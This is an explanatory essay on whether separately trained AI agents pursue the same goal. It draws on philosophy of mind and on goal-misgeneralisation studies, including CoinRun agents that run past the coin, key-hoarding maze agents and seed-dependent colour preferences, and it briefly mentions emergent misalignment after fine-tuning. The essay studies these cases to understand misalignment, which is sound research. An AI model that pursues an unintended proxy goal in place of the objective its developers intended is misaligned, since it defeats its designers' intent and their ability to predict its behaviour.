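# What it means for a model to pursue the same goal across training runs

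## What it would take for two trained systems to have the same goal

Researchers who train artificial agents often describe the result as a goal, saying that the agent learned to reach the exit or to collect yellow objects. They usually apply this description to agents trained the same way as the one they tested, which implies that separate systems can have the same goal. Whether they can is partly a matter for experiment. It is also a version of an old question in the philosophy of mind about what puts two different creatures in the same mental state.

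Suppose a simulated warehouse robot starts each training level somewhere in a room and earns a reward when it reaches a charging dock. The reward is a number that the training program uses to measure success. The developers run the program twice and get two agents, A and B, which both drive straight to the dock in every training level. Do A and B have the same goal?

Each agent is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, determine its policy. A policy is a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step so that actions that led to reward become more likely. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure and produces one trained system. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices,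 such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A and B were trained with different seeds but the same reward. The shared reward is not enough to tell us what either of them pursues, because a trained policy can operate without any reward.

Two training runs can reach different solutions even when they differ by much less than a change of seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small image classifier early in training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and finished training both versions on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness also held fixed. Changing a single weight was enough to send the two versions to different solutions, meaning that the network's error rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same changes had much less effect when made half a percent of the way through training.

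In all the warehouse levels, the dock also stands under the room's only lamp. New rooms of this kind are in distribution, meaning that they come from the same range of situations as the training levels. A room with the dock in a dark corner and the lamp somewhere else is out of distribution, because it differs systematically from the training levels. If A drives to the dock in such a room and B drives to the lamp, B is a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct feedback. If nobody ever builds such a room, A and B will have done exactly the same things, and it will still be unclear whether they were pursuing the same goal.

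### One type, two tokens

In one sense A and B cannot share anything, since they are two systems with two sets of weights. Philosophers deal with this by distinguishing types from tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* traces the distinction to C. S. Peirce, who observed that twenty inscriptions of "the" on a page count as twenty words in one sense and as one word in another. The inscriptions are tokens, and the word they all inscribe is the type. Mental states can be counted the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, when two people believe the same thing, there are two tokens of one type of belief.

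Two trained systems never share a token state, so a claim that they have the same goal has to be a claim about types. But a thing belongs to many types, some of them very broad. Three Honda Civics are tokens of one model, and they are also tokens of a broader type that includes every other car. A and B certainly share at least one type, since both drive towards lit docks. It is harder to say which type the word "goal" refers to.

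Tokens of one type also don't have to look alike. "Tire" and "tyre" are the same word, and on Liebesman's account a child who spells "color" with a k has still written "color". Anyone giving an account of shared goals likewise has to specify how much variation between runs it allows, and what kind.

### Levels at which two systems can match

Two trained systems can match in at least five respects:

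- weights: the same numbers in the same places;
- internal mechanism: the same computation from observation to action, whichever units carry it out;
- behaviour in training: the same actions in every situation of the kind that training covered;
- behaviour in all situations: the same actions in any situation that either system could meet;
- content: goals that are about the same thing.

Two networks with the same design and identical weights have identical mechanisms. If their mechanisms are identical in every detail, they behave identically in every situation, including in training. But networks can also behave identically in training and differently elsewhere, behave identically everywhere through different mechanisms, or implement the same mechanism with different weights.

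Swapping two units in one layer of B's network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the result of any calculation. Most measures of similarity between networks therefore ignore the order of the units, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Researchers disagree about what else to ignore. Some would treat two sets of internal activations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, since the next layer could undo it. Critics reply that this makes far too much equivalent, because once a layer has more units than there are test inputs, all activation patterns of full rank (roughly, those with no redundancy across the inputs) count as the same. Whether two networks have the "same mechanism" thus depends on a prior decision about which differences matter. In the experiment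 by Kwok and colleagues, reordering the units did not undo the divergence between the networks. They took this as a sign of real differences in what the networks had learned, but acknowledged that a better matching method might have succeeded.

Two systems can behave the same way but use different mechanisms. One program can double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, and their outputs will always match. Similarly, A might store a map of the room and plan a route, while B steers by whatever is in view. Klabunde and colleagues point out that similar outputs don't show whether two networks are similar inside, whereas different outputs mean that their internal activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

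Real networks can agree in training and behave differently elsewhere, as in the dock and lamp examples. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) cites BERT, a widely used language model. When researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on a single task with different random initialisations, the resulting models scored about the same on data from the training distribution, but their scores varied widely on data from outside it.

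*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) gives a more striking example, using networks that judge whether shapes are the same or different. In each set-up, five runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how the training program batched the examples. In two of the set-ups, most runs did well on all three out-of-distribution test sets, but one run in one set-up and two in the other did substantially worse on all three. Five runs is a small sample, but because the gap recurs on all three test sets, it seems more likely that the runs learned two different solutions than that they learned the same one with some noise.

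Unlike the others, content may depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Many philosophers conclude that a person there who is exactly like someone on Earth still has beliefs about a different substance. Others reply that the two share a desire, which explains why both head for the kitchen when they come in thirsty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). On the first view, two robots with identical weights could have different goals if one trained among docks and the other among things that only looked like docks. The issue hardly arises for A and B, since they trained in the same rooms.

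Agents could share a goal and still act differently in some situations. For example, two people who both want to reach the station may take different streets because one of them has an old map. So two systems probably don't need to match in all their behaviour to have the same goal.

### Dispositions, functional roles and realisers

Before anyone moves the lamp, A and B differ in their dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that objects can differ in what they would do, even if they never do it. The simplest analysis is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

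That analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, but many philosophers hold that it is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing only prevents it from breaking. Similarly, if robot A's wheel jams whenever the floor is dark, A will fail to reach a dock in a dark corner even though it is disposed to go there. A test outside the training distribution is good evidence about an agent's dispositions, but an agent can fail it for reasons other than lacking the disposition.

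A goal is also unlikely to be one simple disposition. Someone who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet, which counts against defining mental states by behaviour alone. Functionalists instead identify a state by its functional role, which is the pattern of its causes and effects, including its effects on other states. On a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. The realiser is the mechanism that fills the role in a given system. It might be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something else in another creature, a possibility called multiple realisability.

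Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is a role or whatever fills that role. Suppose that A and B each contain a state that is triggered by seeing a dock and makes moving toward the dock more likely, but that different circuits fill this role in each system. Role functionalists would say that A and B are in the same state, because they identify the state with the higher-level property of having something that fills the role. Realiser functionalists identify the state with whatever fills the role, so they would say that A and B are in different states that fit the same description.

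### Four candidate answers

On one view, having a particular goal consists in having a particular feature, perhaps a circuit or a pattern of activation. Separately trained systems would then have the same goal if they all had that feature.

Another view is that two runs have the same goal when something in each plays the same role, meaning that it responds to the same circumstances and steers behaviour in the same way. Different mechanisms can play this role in different runs.

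A goal could also be a family of dispositions. "Seeks the dock" would then cover many tendencies, such as turning towards docks, going round obstacles to reach them and stopping on arrival. Runs would share the goal if their tendencies overlapped enough, even if no one tendency was common to them all. Philosophers call this family resemblance.

The remaining answer is that a goal is a pattern in a system's behaviour, relative to whoever is interpreting it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, among others, hold that when we attribute beliefs and desires, we are making sense of behaviour by standards of reason, not naming a part of the machinery. Two runs would then share a goal when the same attribution makes sense of both, and observers with different purposes might group the runs differently.

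### From one trained system to all of them

Two systems having the same goal differs from one system keeping its goal over time. A's weights may change with further training while its goal persists, much as a human brain can shift a function to different tissue after an injury. But each later version of A developed from an earlier one, and that history may be part of what makes it the same goal. Neither A nor B developed from the other, so if they share a goal, either the training procedure pushed both runs the same way or they happen to be alike.

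A finding that two training runs are alike applies only to the stage of training at which they were compared. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained models from different seeds and measured how much their next-word predictions differed at successive points in training. After a uniform start, the models converged sharply, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did.

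This matters in practice because researchers often study one trained system and report a finding about every system trained that way. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", a particular trained model, from the "procedure" that made it (the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function). To support claims about the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. For a performance score L(s) that depends on the seed s, they recommend estimating the average over seeds, E[L(S)]. An average summarises accuracy well but goals badly, because if three of five trained systems drive to the dock and two drive to the lamp, the average describes none of them.

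Claims about a training procedure also vary in strength. "Agents trained this way head for the lamp" might mean that every run produces an agent that does so. It might instead be a generalization like "dogs bark", which, as Liebesman remarks, is true even though basenjis don't bark. A single run isn't enough to distinguish between these two claims.

Repeated training runs have given mixed results. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage in training when small language models score below chance on sentences with a repeated name. This dip appeared in all nine runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights. The claim covers only behaviour and the response to edited inputs, so the mechanism may or may not have been the same. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found less consistency in emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning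 on a narrow set of harmful examples. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-source models showed it consistently across seeds.

Political leanings are more consistent across training runs for some models and training methods than for others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five methods of shaping a pretrained model's answers, on three models with three random seeds each. Agreement with Democratic positions varied about six times as much between seeds in the least stable combination of model and method as in the most stable.

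The same runs can agree in one respect and differ in another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model all got a perfect score for reasoning in Greek. Their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or the training recipe had produced, and the share of questions they never answered in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Someone with only one of those runs could not have known which of its traits the other two shared.

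## The CoinRun agents: one goal reported across many runs

A real experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, resembles the case of the warehouse robots, whose dock always stood under a lamp. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn reward. Since the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that learned to reach the end would score as well as one that learned to collect coins.

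Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of these the agents learn. The paper, first circulated in 2021, is the source of the claim that CoinRun agents learn to "move right". They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The designers meant the agents to learn to collect the coin (the intended objective), but the agents' behaviour appeared to optimise moving right (the behavioural objective). Langosco and colleagues wrote in the conference version that the result "demonstrates" that the agent learned this proxy, but changed the verb to "suggests" in a later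 revision.

A character that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident, so testing whether it ignores the coin requires a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if it could not see it. Their agents missed it slightly less often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar gap for a newly trained agent, which got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. If a gap of under four points is more than noise, the coin had a small influence on the agent that "move right" doesn't account for. The influence was weak enough that in one level the agent reached the end with the coin behind it and kept jumping up and down without turning back.

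### Moving a few of the coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an independent replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins placed anywhere.

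It is doubtful that 2 per cent is typical. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the original experiments included no share between zero and 2 per cent. They also prove a theorem that explains why a small share may not be enough. If rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. So if training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this is possible. The policy that training finds depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm.

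In their own experiments, a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in one corner. Standard training produced mice that sought the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish instead, moving it off the dish in 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop mice from seeking the dish. They plot averages over seeds, which near these thresholds could hide that some seeds produced cheese-seekers and others corner-seekers.

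A claim about "agents trained on CoinRun" therefore has to specify the mix of levels, because changing one level in fifty can alter what the agents appear to pursue.

### Agents and devices

An agent that runs capably to the wrong place has failed differently from one that gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues formalise this distinction with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method builds on Dennett's idea that we can predict a system either from how it works or by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and goals. Physics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. In the formal version, a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent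 is a system described by the reward function it tries to maximise.

The calculation starts from a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. For each candidate reward function R, let p_agt(τ | R) be the probability that a system pursuing R would produce τ, and let η_agt(R) be the weight that R gets before anyone has seen the behaviour. Adding these up over all candidates gives the agent mixture:

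p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The device mixture does the same for every candidate device d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

For a device, the probability of τ is the chance that running d in the environment produces it. For an agent, we also need a theory of how a system with a given goal behaves. Under one popular theory, the probability of a trajectory increases exponentially with its total reward.

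Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the out-of-distribution test and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there. In other words, the policy does badly by the intended objective, yet a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over behavioural objectives, which says how probable each goal is in light of the behaviour:

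η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Two policies can both meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation while pursuing different goals. Comparing their goals requires the posterior over reward functions, and even that can separate only reward functions that predict different behaviour in the tests that have been run. If two reward functions make the observed trajectories equally likely, the evidence doesn't change their relative probability. There is a mathematical literature on this problem.

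Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory. The first two numerical columns give negative natural logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
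| System wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| System finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the misgeneralising one, the agent mixture gives the behaviour a probability of e^−14.1 and the device mixture gives it e^−30. The ratio between them is e^15.9, or about eight million to one. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two descriptions, so the probability of "agent" is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), or about 0.9999999. Devices predict the behaviour badly because a device in this set-up responds only to the type of cell directly in front of it, so it cannot head for a distant square. The hypothesis that the system is going to that square predicts nearly every step.

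Langosco and colleagues constructed these trajectories themselves, without using a neural network. For the misgeneralising row, they used the shortest path to the old goal position. The table therefore shows that the formula can recognise goal pursuit that was built in deliberately. They did not apply the formula to the CoinRun agents, and they acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The conclusion that those agents "move right" comes from watching them play and from some further tests.

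The CoinRun agents might not count as agents under the formula. Orseau and colleagues describe a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. The device mixture predicts its behavior far better than the agent mixture does (20.1 against 45.6), even though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. "Push right, and jump when something is in the way" looks like a similar rule, and a sufficiently rich set of devices might include it.

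The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another example from Orseau and colleagues, a system heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. When the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, the device mixture scores better than the agent mixture, at 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). When agents can switch goals, the agent score improves to 30.3 and the verdict changes from device to agent, although the trajectory is the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call their definition of agency relative.

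### Right, or the wall?

In training, the coin was always beside a tall wall, so "move to the wall" would explain the agents' behaviour just as well as "move right" does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that objectives other than the ones they name might account for the behaviour, and say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes. But they did test the wall hypothesis, by letting the character walk through the end wall. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

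This is good evidence that the wall isn't the agent's target. It is weaker evidence for "move right" specifically, because "get as far as possible from the start" predicts the same thing. The agent's failure to come back may not show that it wasn't seeking the wall. Training never put the reward to the character's left, so the agent may never have learned to turn round. But that wouldn't explain why it didn't stop at the wall.

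Another part of the same network still responded to the wall. PPO, the algorithm used to train these agents, trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices during training. In these agents, the actor and critic share the same visual layers. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the character through it.

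Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic learned different proxies, "move right" for the actor and "move to the wall" for the critic. The conclusion about the critic can be disputed, because a critic forecasts reward, and in training the reward came at the wall, so a high estimate there need not mean that the critic has the wall as a goal. Only the actor controls the character after training, which is a reason to identify the agent's goal with the actor's. But the mismatch is a problem for anyone who thinks that a shared goal is a shared internal feature, because two components of one network, trained once, generalized differently from the same experience. Before asking whether another run has the same feature, one would have to say which component it should be in.

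### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, moving right earned full reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game, Keys and Chests, in which the proxy was imperfect from the start. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and test levels reversed the ratio.

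In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues explicitly take the intentional stance, describing the agent's objective as to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that training favoured this objective partly because keys are more frequent targets than chests.

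That description could fit agents that behave quite differently. One run might produce an agent that opens any chest it passes, and another an agent that visits chests only when no key is in sight. Both collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Whether they have the same goal depends on how finely one describes what each agent pursues, and "sometimes" doesn't specify a level of detail.

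One could describe an agent's mixed objective as a list of scores, one for each object, and compare two runs score by score. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek objects of a particular shape and colour, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their data don't show how much the scores vary when only the seed changes.

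### What the seeds had in common

The claim that separate CoinRun runs share a goal is based on one sentence about all the game experiments, including one with a maze agent trained on a yellow line and tested with a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues write in the conference version that the behaviour "is consistent across ten random seeds", and in the later revision they refer to "multiple random seeds for training". Neither sentence specifies how much the results varied between seeds. "Consistent" could mean that all ten agents ran past the coin at about the same rate, or only that each did so more often than not.

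Even if all ten agents behaved alike, the training procedure might sometimes produce a different kind of agent. A procedure that did so in a quarter of its runs would still yield ten matching agents about one time in eighteen. Ten seeds are enough to show that running to the end is the usual outcome, but too few to rule out others. The runs also had a lot in common by design, including the architecture, the algorithm and the way the levels were generated, so the result doesn't imply that a different kind of network would generalise in the same way.

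The seeds shared a pattern of behaviour in tests that the researchers had chosen. Langosco and colleagues did not compare the mechanisms behind it from seed to seed. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give an idea of the work this would take in *Understanding RL Vision*, which studied a different CoinRun network, trained for about two billion steps on the original version of the game. They collected the image patches that most strongly activated one of its layers and found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws (a hazard in the game) and left-facing walls. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. But when they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share rose to 32.20 per cent, so the edited network must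 have had some other way of detecting them. The list of features was therefore incomplete even for one network. Comparing ten seeds would mean repeating this work for each of them and then deciding which features count as the same.

It is also unclear whether the agents from all ten seeds would behave alike in other tests. Langosco and colleagues attribute the 114 passages through the permeable wall to "the agent", so they may not cover all ten. Moving the coin cannot distinguish an agent that moves right from one that heads for the wall, because with a solid wall both run to the end of the level and stay there. If one of the ten seeds had produced an agent that heads for the wall, it would have looked consistent with the rest in the moved-coin test.

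## The maze agents: same training, different preferences

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. Another team has since studied one of their experiments, set in a maze, over hundreds of training runs.

In the original experiment, an agent controlling a mouse learns to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appears in a new place in each randomly generated maze. The test mazes contain a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. Position favours neither object, so the agent has to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalised by colour, and proposed "navigating to the yellow object" as its behavioural objective. They call this goal misgeneralisation only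 if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines rather than gems. The training reward doesn't settle that, since the only rewarding object was both yellow and a line.

### Rebuilding the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the original code and found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64, so in the largest mazes an object covers only a few pixels, and sometimes none. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent can't choose a line that is missing from its input, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak.

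They built a simpler version in which every maze is 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, and the objects have pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. A typical experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Every agent faced the same 1,000 held-out levels in each test.

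Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded two numbers per agent. One was average episode length, which they used to measure capability because a trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving one takes about 96. An agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest would have a misleadingly high average, though they rarely saw this happen.

The other number, the agent's preference, was the share of levels in which it reached a given object first. As in CoinRun, a baseline is needed because agents sometimes touch an object by accident. In mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek count 80 per cent as a full preference. The original 89 per cent isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out some crossings.

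### A green line instead of a red one

The first 100 agents were trained on a yellow line, and their behavior mostly matched the original finding. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem and reached it efficiently, although several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the same agents with a green line instead of the red one. Most were still capable, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became much less capable.

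If these agents simply preferred colour to shape, it shouldn't matter whether the line is red or green, since neither is yellow. But the network receives each image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent came to rely mainly on one channel, which varied with the seed. An agent that relies on red will miss a green line and go to the gem, whereas an agent that relies on green will detect the line and prefer it.

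This doesn't explain why the red line hadn't divided the agents in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels and could make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more similar. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

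If the channel explanation is right, an individual agent that relies on green should prefer a green line to a red one on a black background. It should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because only the gem shows up in the green channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56), which was less than they had expected. Chance variation in the tests can't account for much of the remaining 44 per cent, because with 1,000 levels per test the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The agents must differ in other ways too, or the relationship isn't a straight line.

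### What the channels leave unexplained

Shape probably accounts for some of the rest. A pure yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as a pure green line. An agent that relied on green and ignored shape would detect both equally well, so the green channel alone can't explain why some agents preferred the line. Those agents must also have responded to something else, such as the object's shape or the number of pixels it covers.

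Ramanauskas and Şimşek name their agents by seed. Agent-8894, trained on black backgrounds, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on green would have preferred the gem to the red line. They suggest that Agent-8894 learned about both colour and shape, and that it prefers green but has a stronger preference for the line shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected no goal misgeneralisation because the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. The researchers say they don't know why.

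Avoidance may be part of the answer. In other tests, agents trained on the red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent that fully preferred the red line but ignored the other one should choose red less often than that, so the agents may have been steering around the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek speculate that the agents treat blue and green lines as walls. If so, some agents might also avoid a yellow line because of the green in it.

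### Four agents and three tests

The table below shows the choices of four agents that training on a yellow line with a black background could produce. The first three are idealised. The first two each rely on one channel and prefer lines when they detect two objects. The third responds only to red and green together, so it actually seeks yellow. The fourth is Agent-8894, whose choice in the middle column is inferred from its ranking.

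| Agent | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on green | gem | green line | green line |
| Relies on red | red line | gem | red line |
| Seeks yellow | gem | gem | no preference |
| Agent-8894 | red line | green line | green line |

The red-line test alone would suggest that the first and third agents prefer yellow and the other two prefer lines. The green-line test alone would separate the first and third agents, grouping the first with Agent-8894 and the second with the yellow-seeker. No two agents make the same choices on all three tests.

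Something like this almost certainly happened among the first 100 real agents. Only a few of them failed to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the green line to the yellow gem. Some agents must therefore have preferred the yellow gem in the first test and the green line in the second. The agents already had these different dispositions before anyone put a green line in the maze.

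The maze tests give us little basis for deciding whether the agents have different goals or have the same goal and see it differently. They show only which objects an agent detects and moves towards. If a colour-blind man waiting for a yellow bus gets on a green one by mistake, we have further evidence of what he wanted when he gets off after being told. To find out whether an agent represents a target separately from the features it uses to detect one, we would have to study the inside of its network.

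"Colour" and "shape" were probably the wrong terms for either description. An agent that relies wholly on the green channel can't tell a yellow gem from a green or white one, because all three have full green. "Prefers yellow" therefore attributes a distinction to the agent that only the observer makes. "Goes to lines that are bright in the green channel" predicts its choices better, and it combines part of what we call colour with part of what we call shape. The original test forced a choice between colour and shape because the experimenters had sorted the objects that way. How finely to describe a goal is a general problem, but in this case the coarse description gave a wrong prediction in the next test.

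### One agent in 512

After noticing outliers in these results, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has full red, green and blue values, which gives an agent three channels to learn from. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual cases.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied on blue would do this, because the yellow line has no blue in it. But Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both had a very high preference for blue lines without showing the same behaviour, so reliance on blue may not fully explain it. Unlike Agent-410, Agent-1278 lost its capability when it had to choose between a red line and a green line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were of a single primary colour, yet it strongly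 favoured purple lines.

Some of this is to be expected, because a search through 22 measurements on each of 512 agents is bound to turn up agents that are unique in some respect. One agent preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which was almost certainly a statistical artefact, according to Ramanauskas and Şimşek. A strong preference over 1,000 levels is not an artefact, so Agent-439 really does behave differently. It is much less certain how often training produces such an agent, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 20,000.

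If the true rate is one in 512, ten runs have about a 2 per cent chance of including such an agent, and a 95 per cent chance would require around 1,500 runs. "Agents trained this way prefer the yellow line to the white gem" is at best a generalisation that allows exceptions, as "dogs bark" does, and Agent-439 is one of them.

### Underspecification

The maze results are an example of underspecification, which means that the training data fit several solutions equally well and those solutions come apart in new situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, brought the problem to wide attention. They define it for predictors. A predictor f takes an input X and guesses its label Y, and a loss ℓ measures how bad the guess is. The predictor's risk on the training distribution P is its average loss there:

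R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that all have about the same, nearly optimal risk. Testing these predictors on more data from P won't distinguish them, so D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which probe a predictor with inputs chosen to show how it generalises.

In one of their cases, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on those four types, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was not used in training.

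They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which learning the wrong solution improves performance on the training data. For example, another group's skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis, so well-trained networks would all tend to use it, and retraining with a new seed should produce the same defect. When training is underspecified, the defect gives no advantage on the training data, and identically trained networks can have different defects.

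But training runs can agree even when the reward is underspecified. Langosco and colleagues say the training reward was underspecified in both CoinRun and the maze, yet the CoinRun agents reportedly all ran past the coin. The biases of the network and the training algorithm can push every run towards the same solution even when the data allow several. Disagreement between seeds is good evidence that training left the goal open, but agreement could mean that either the data or something else, such as these biases, settled it.

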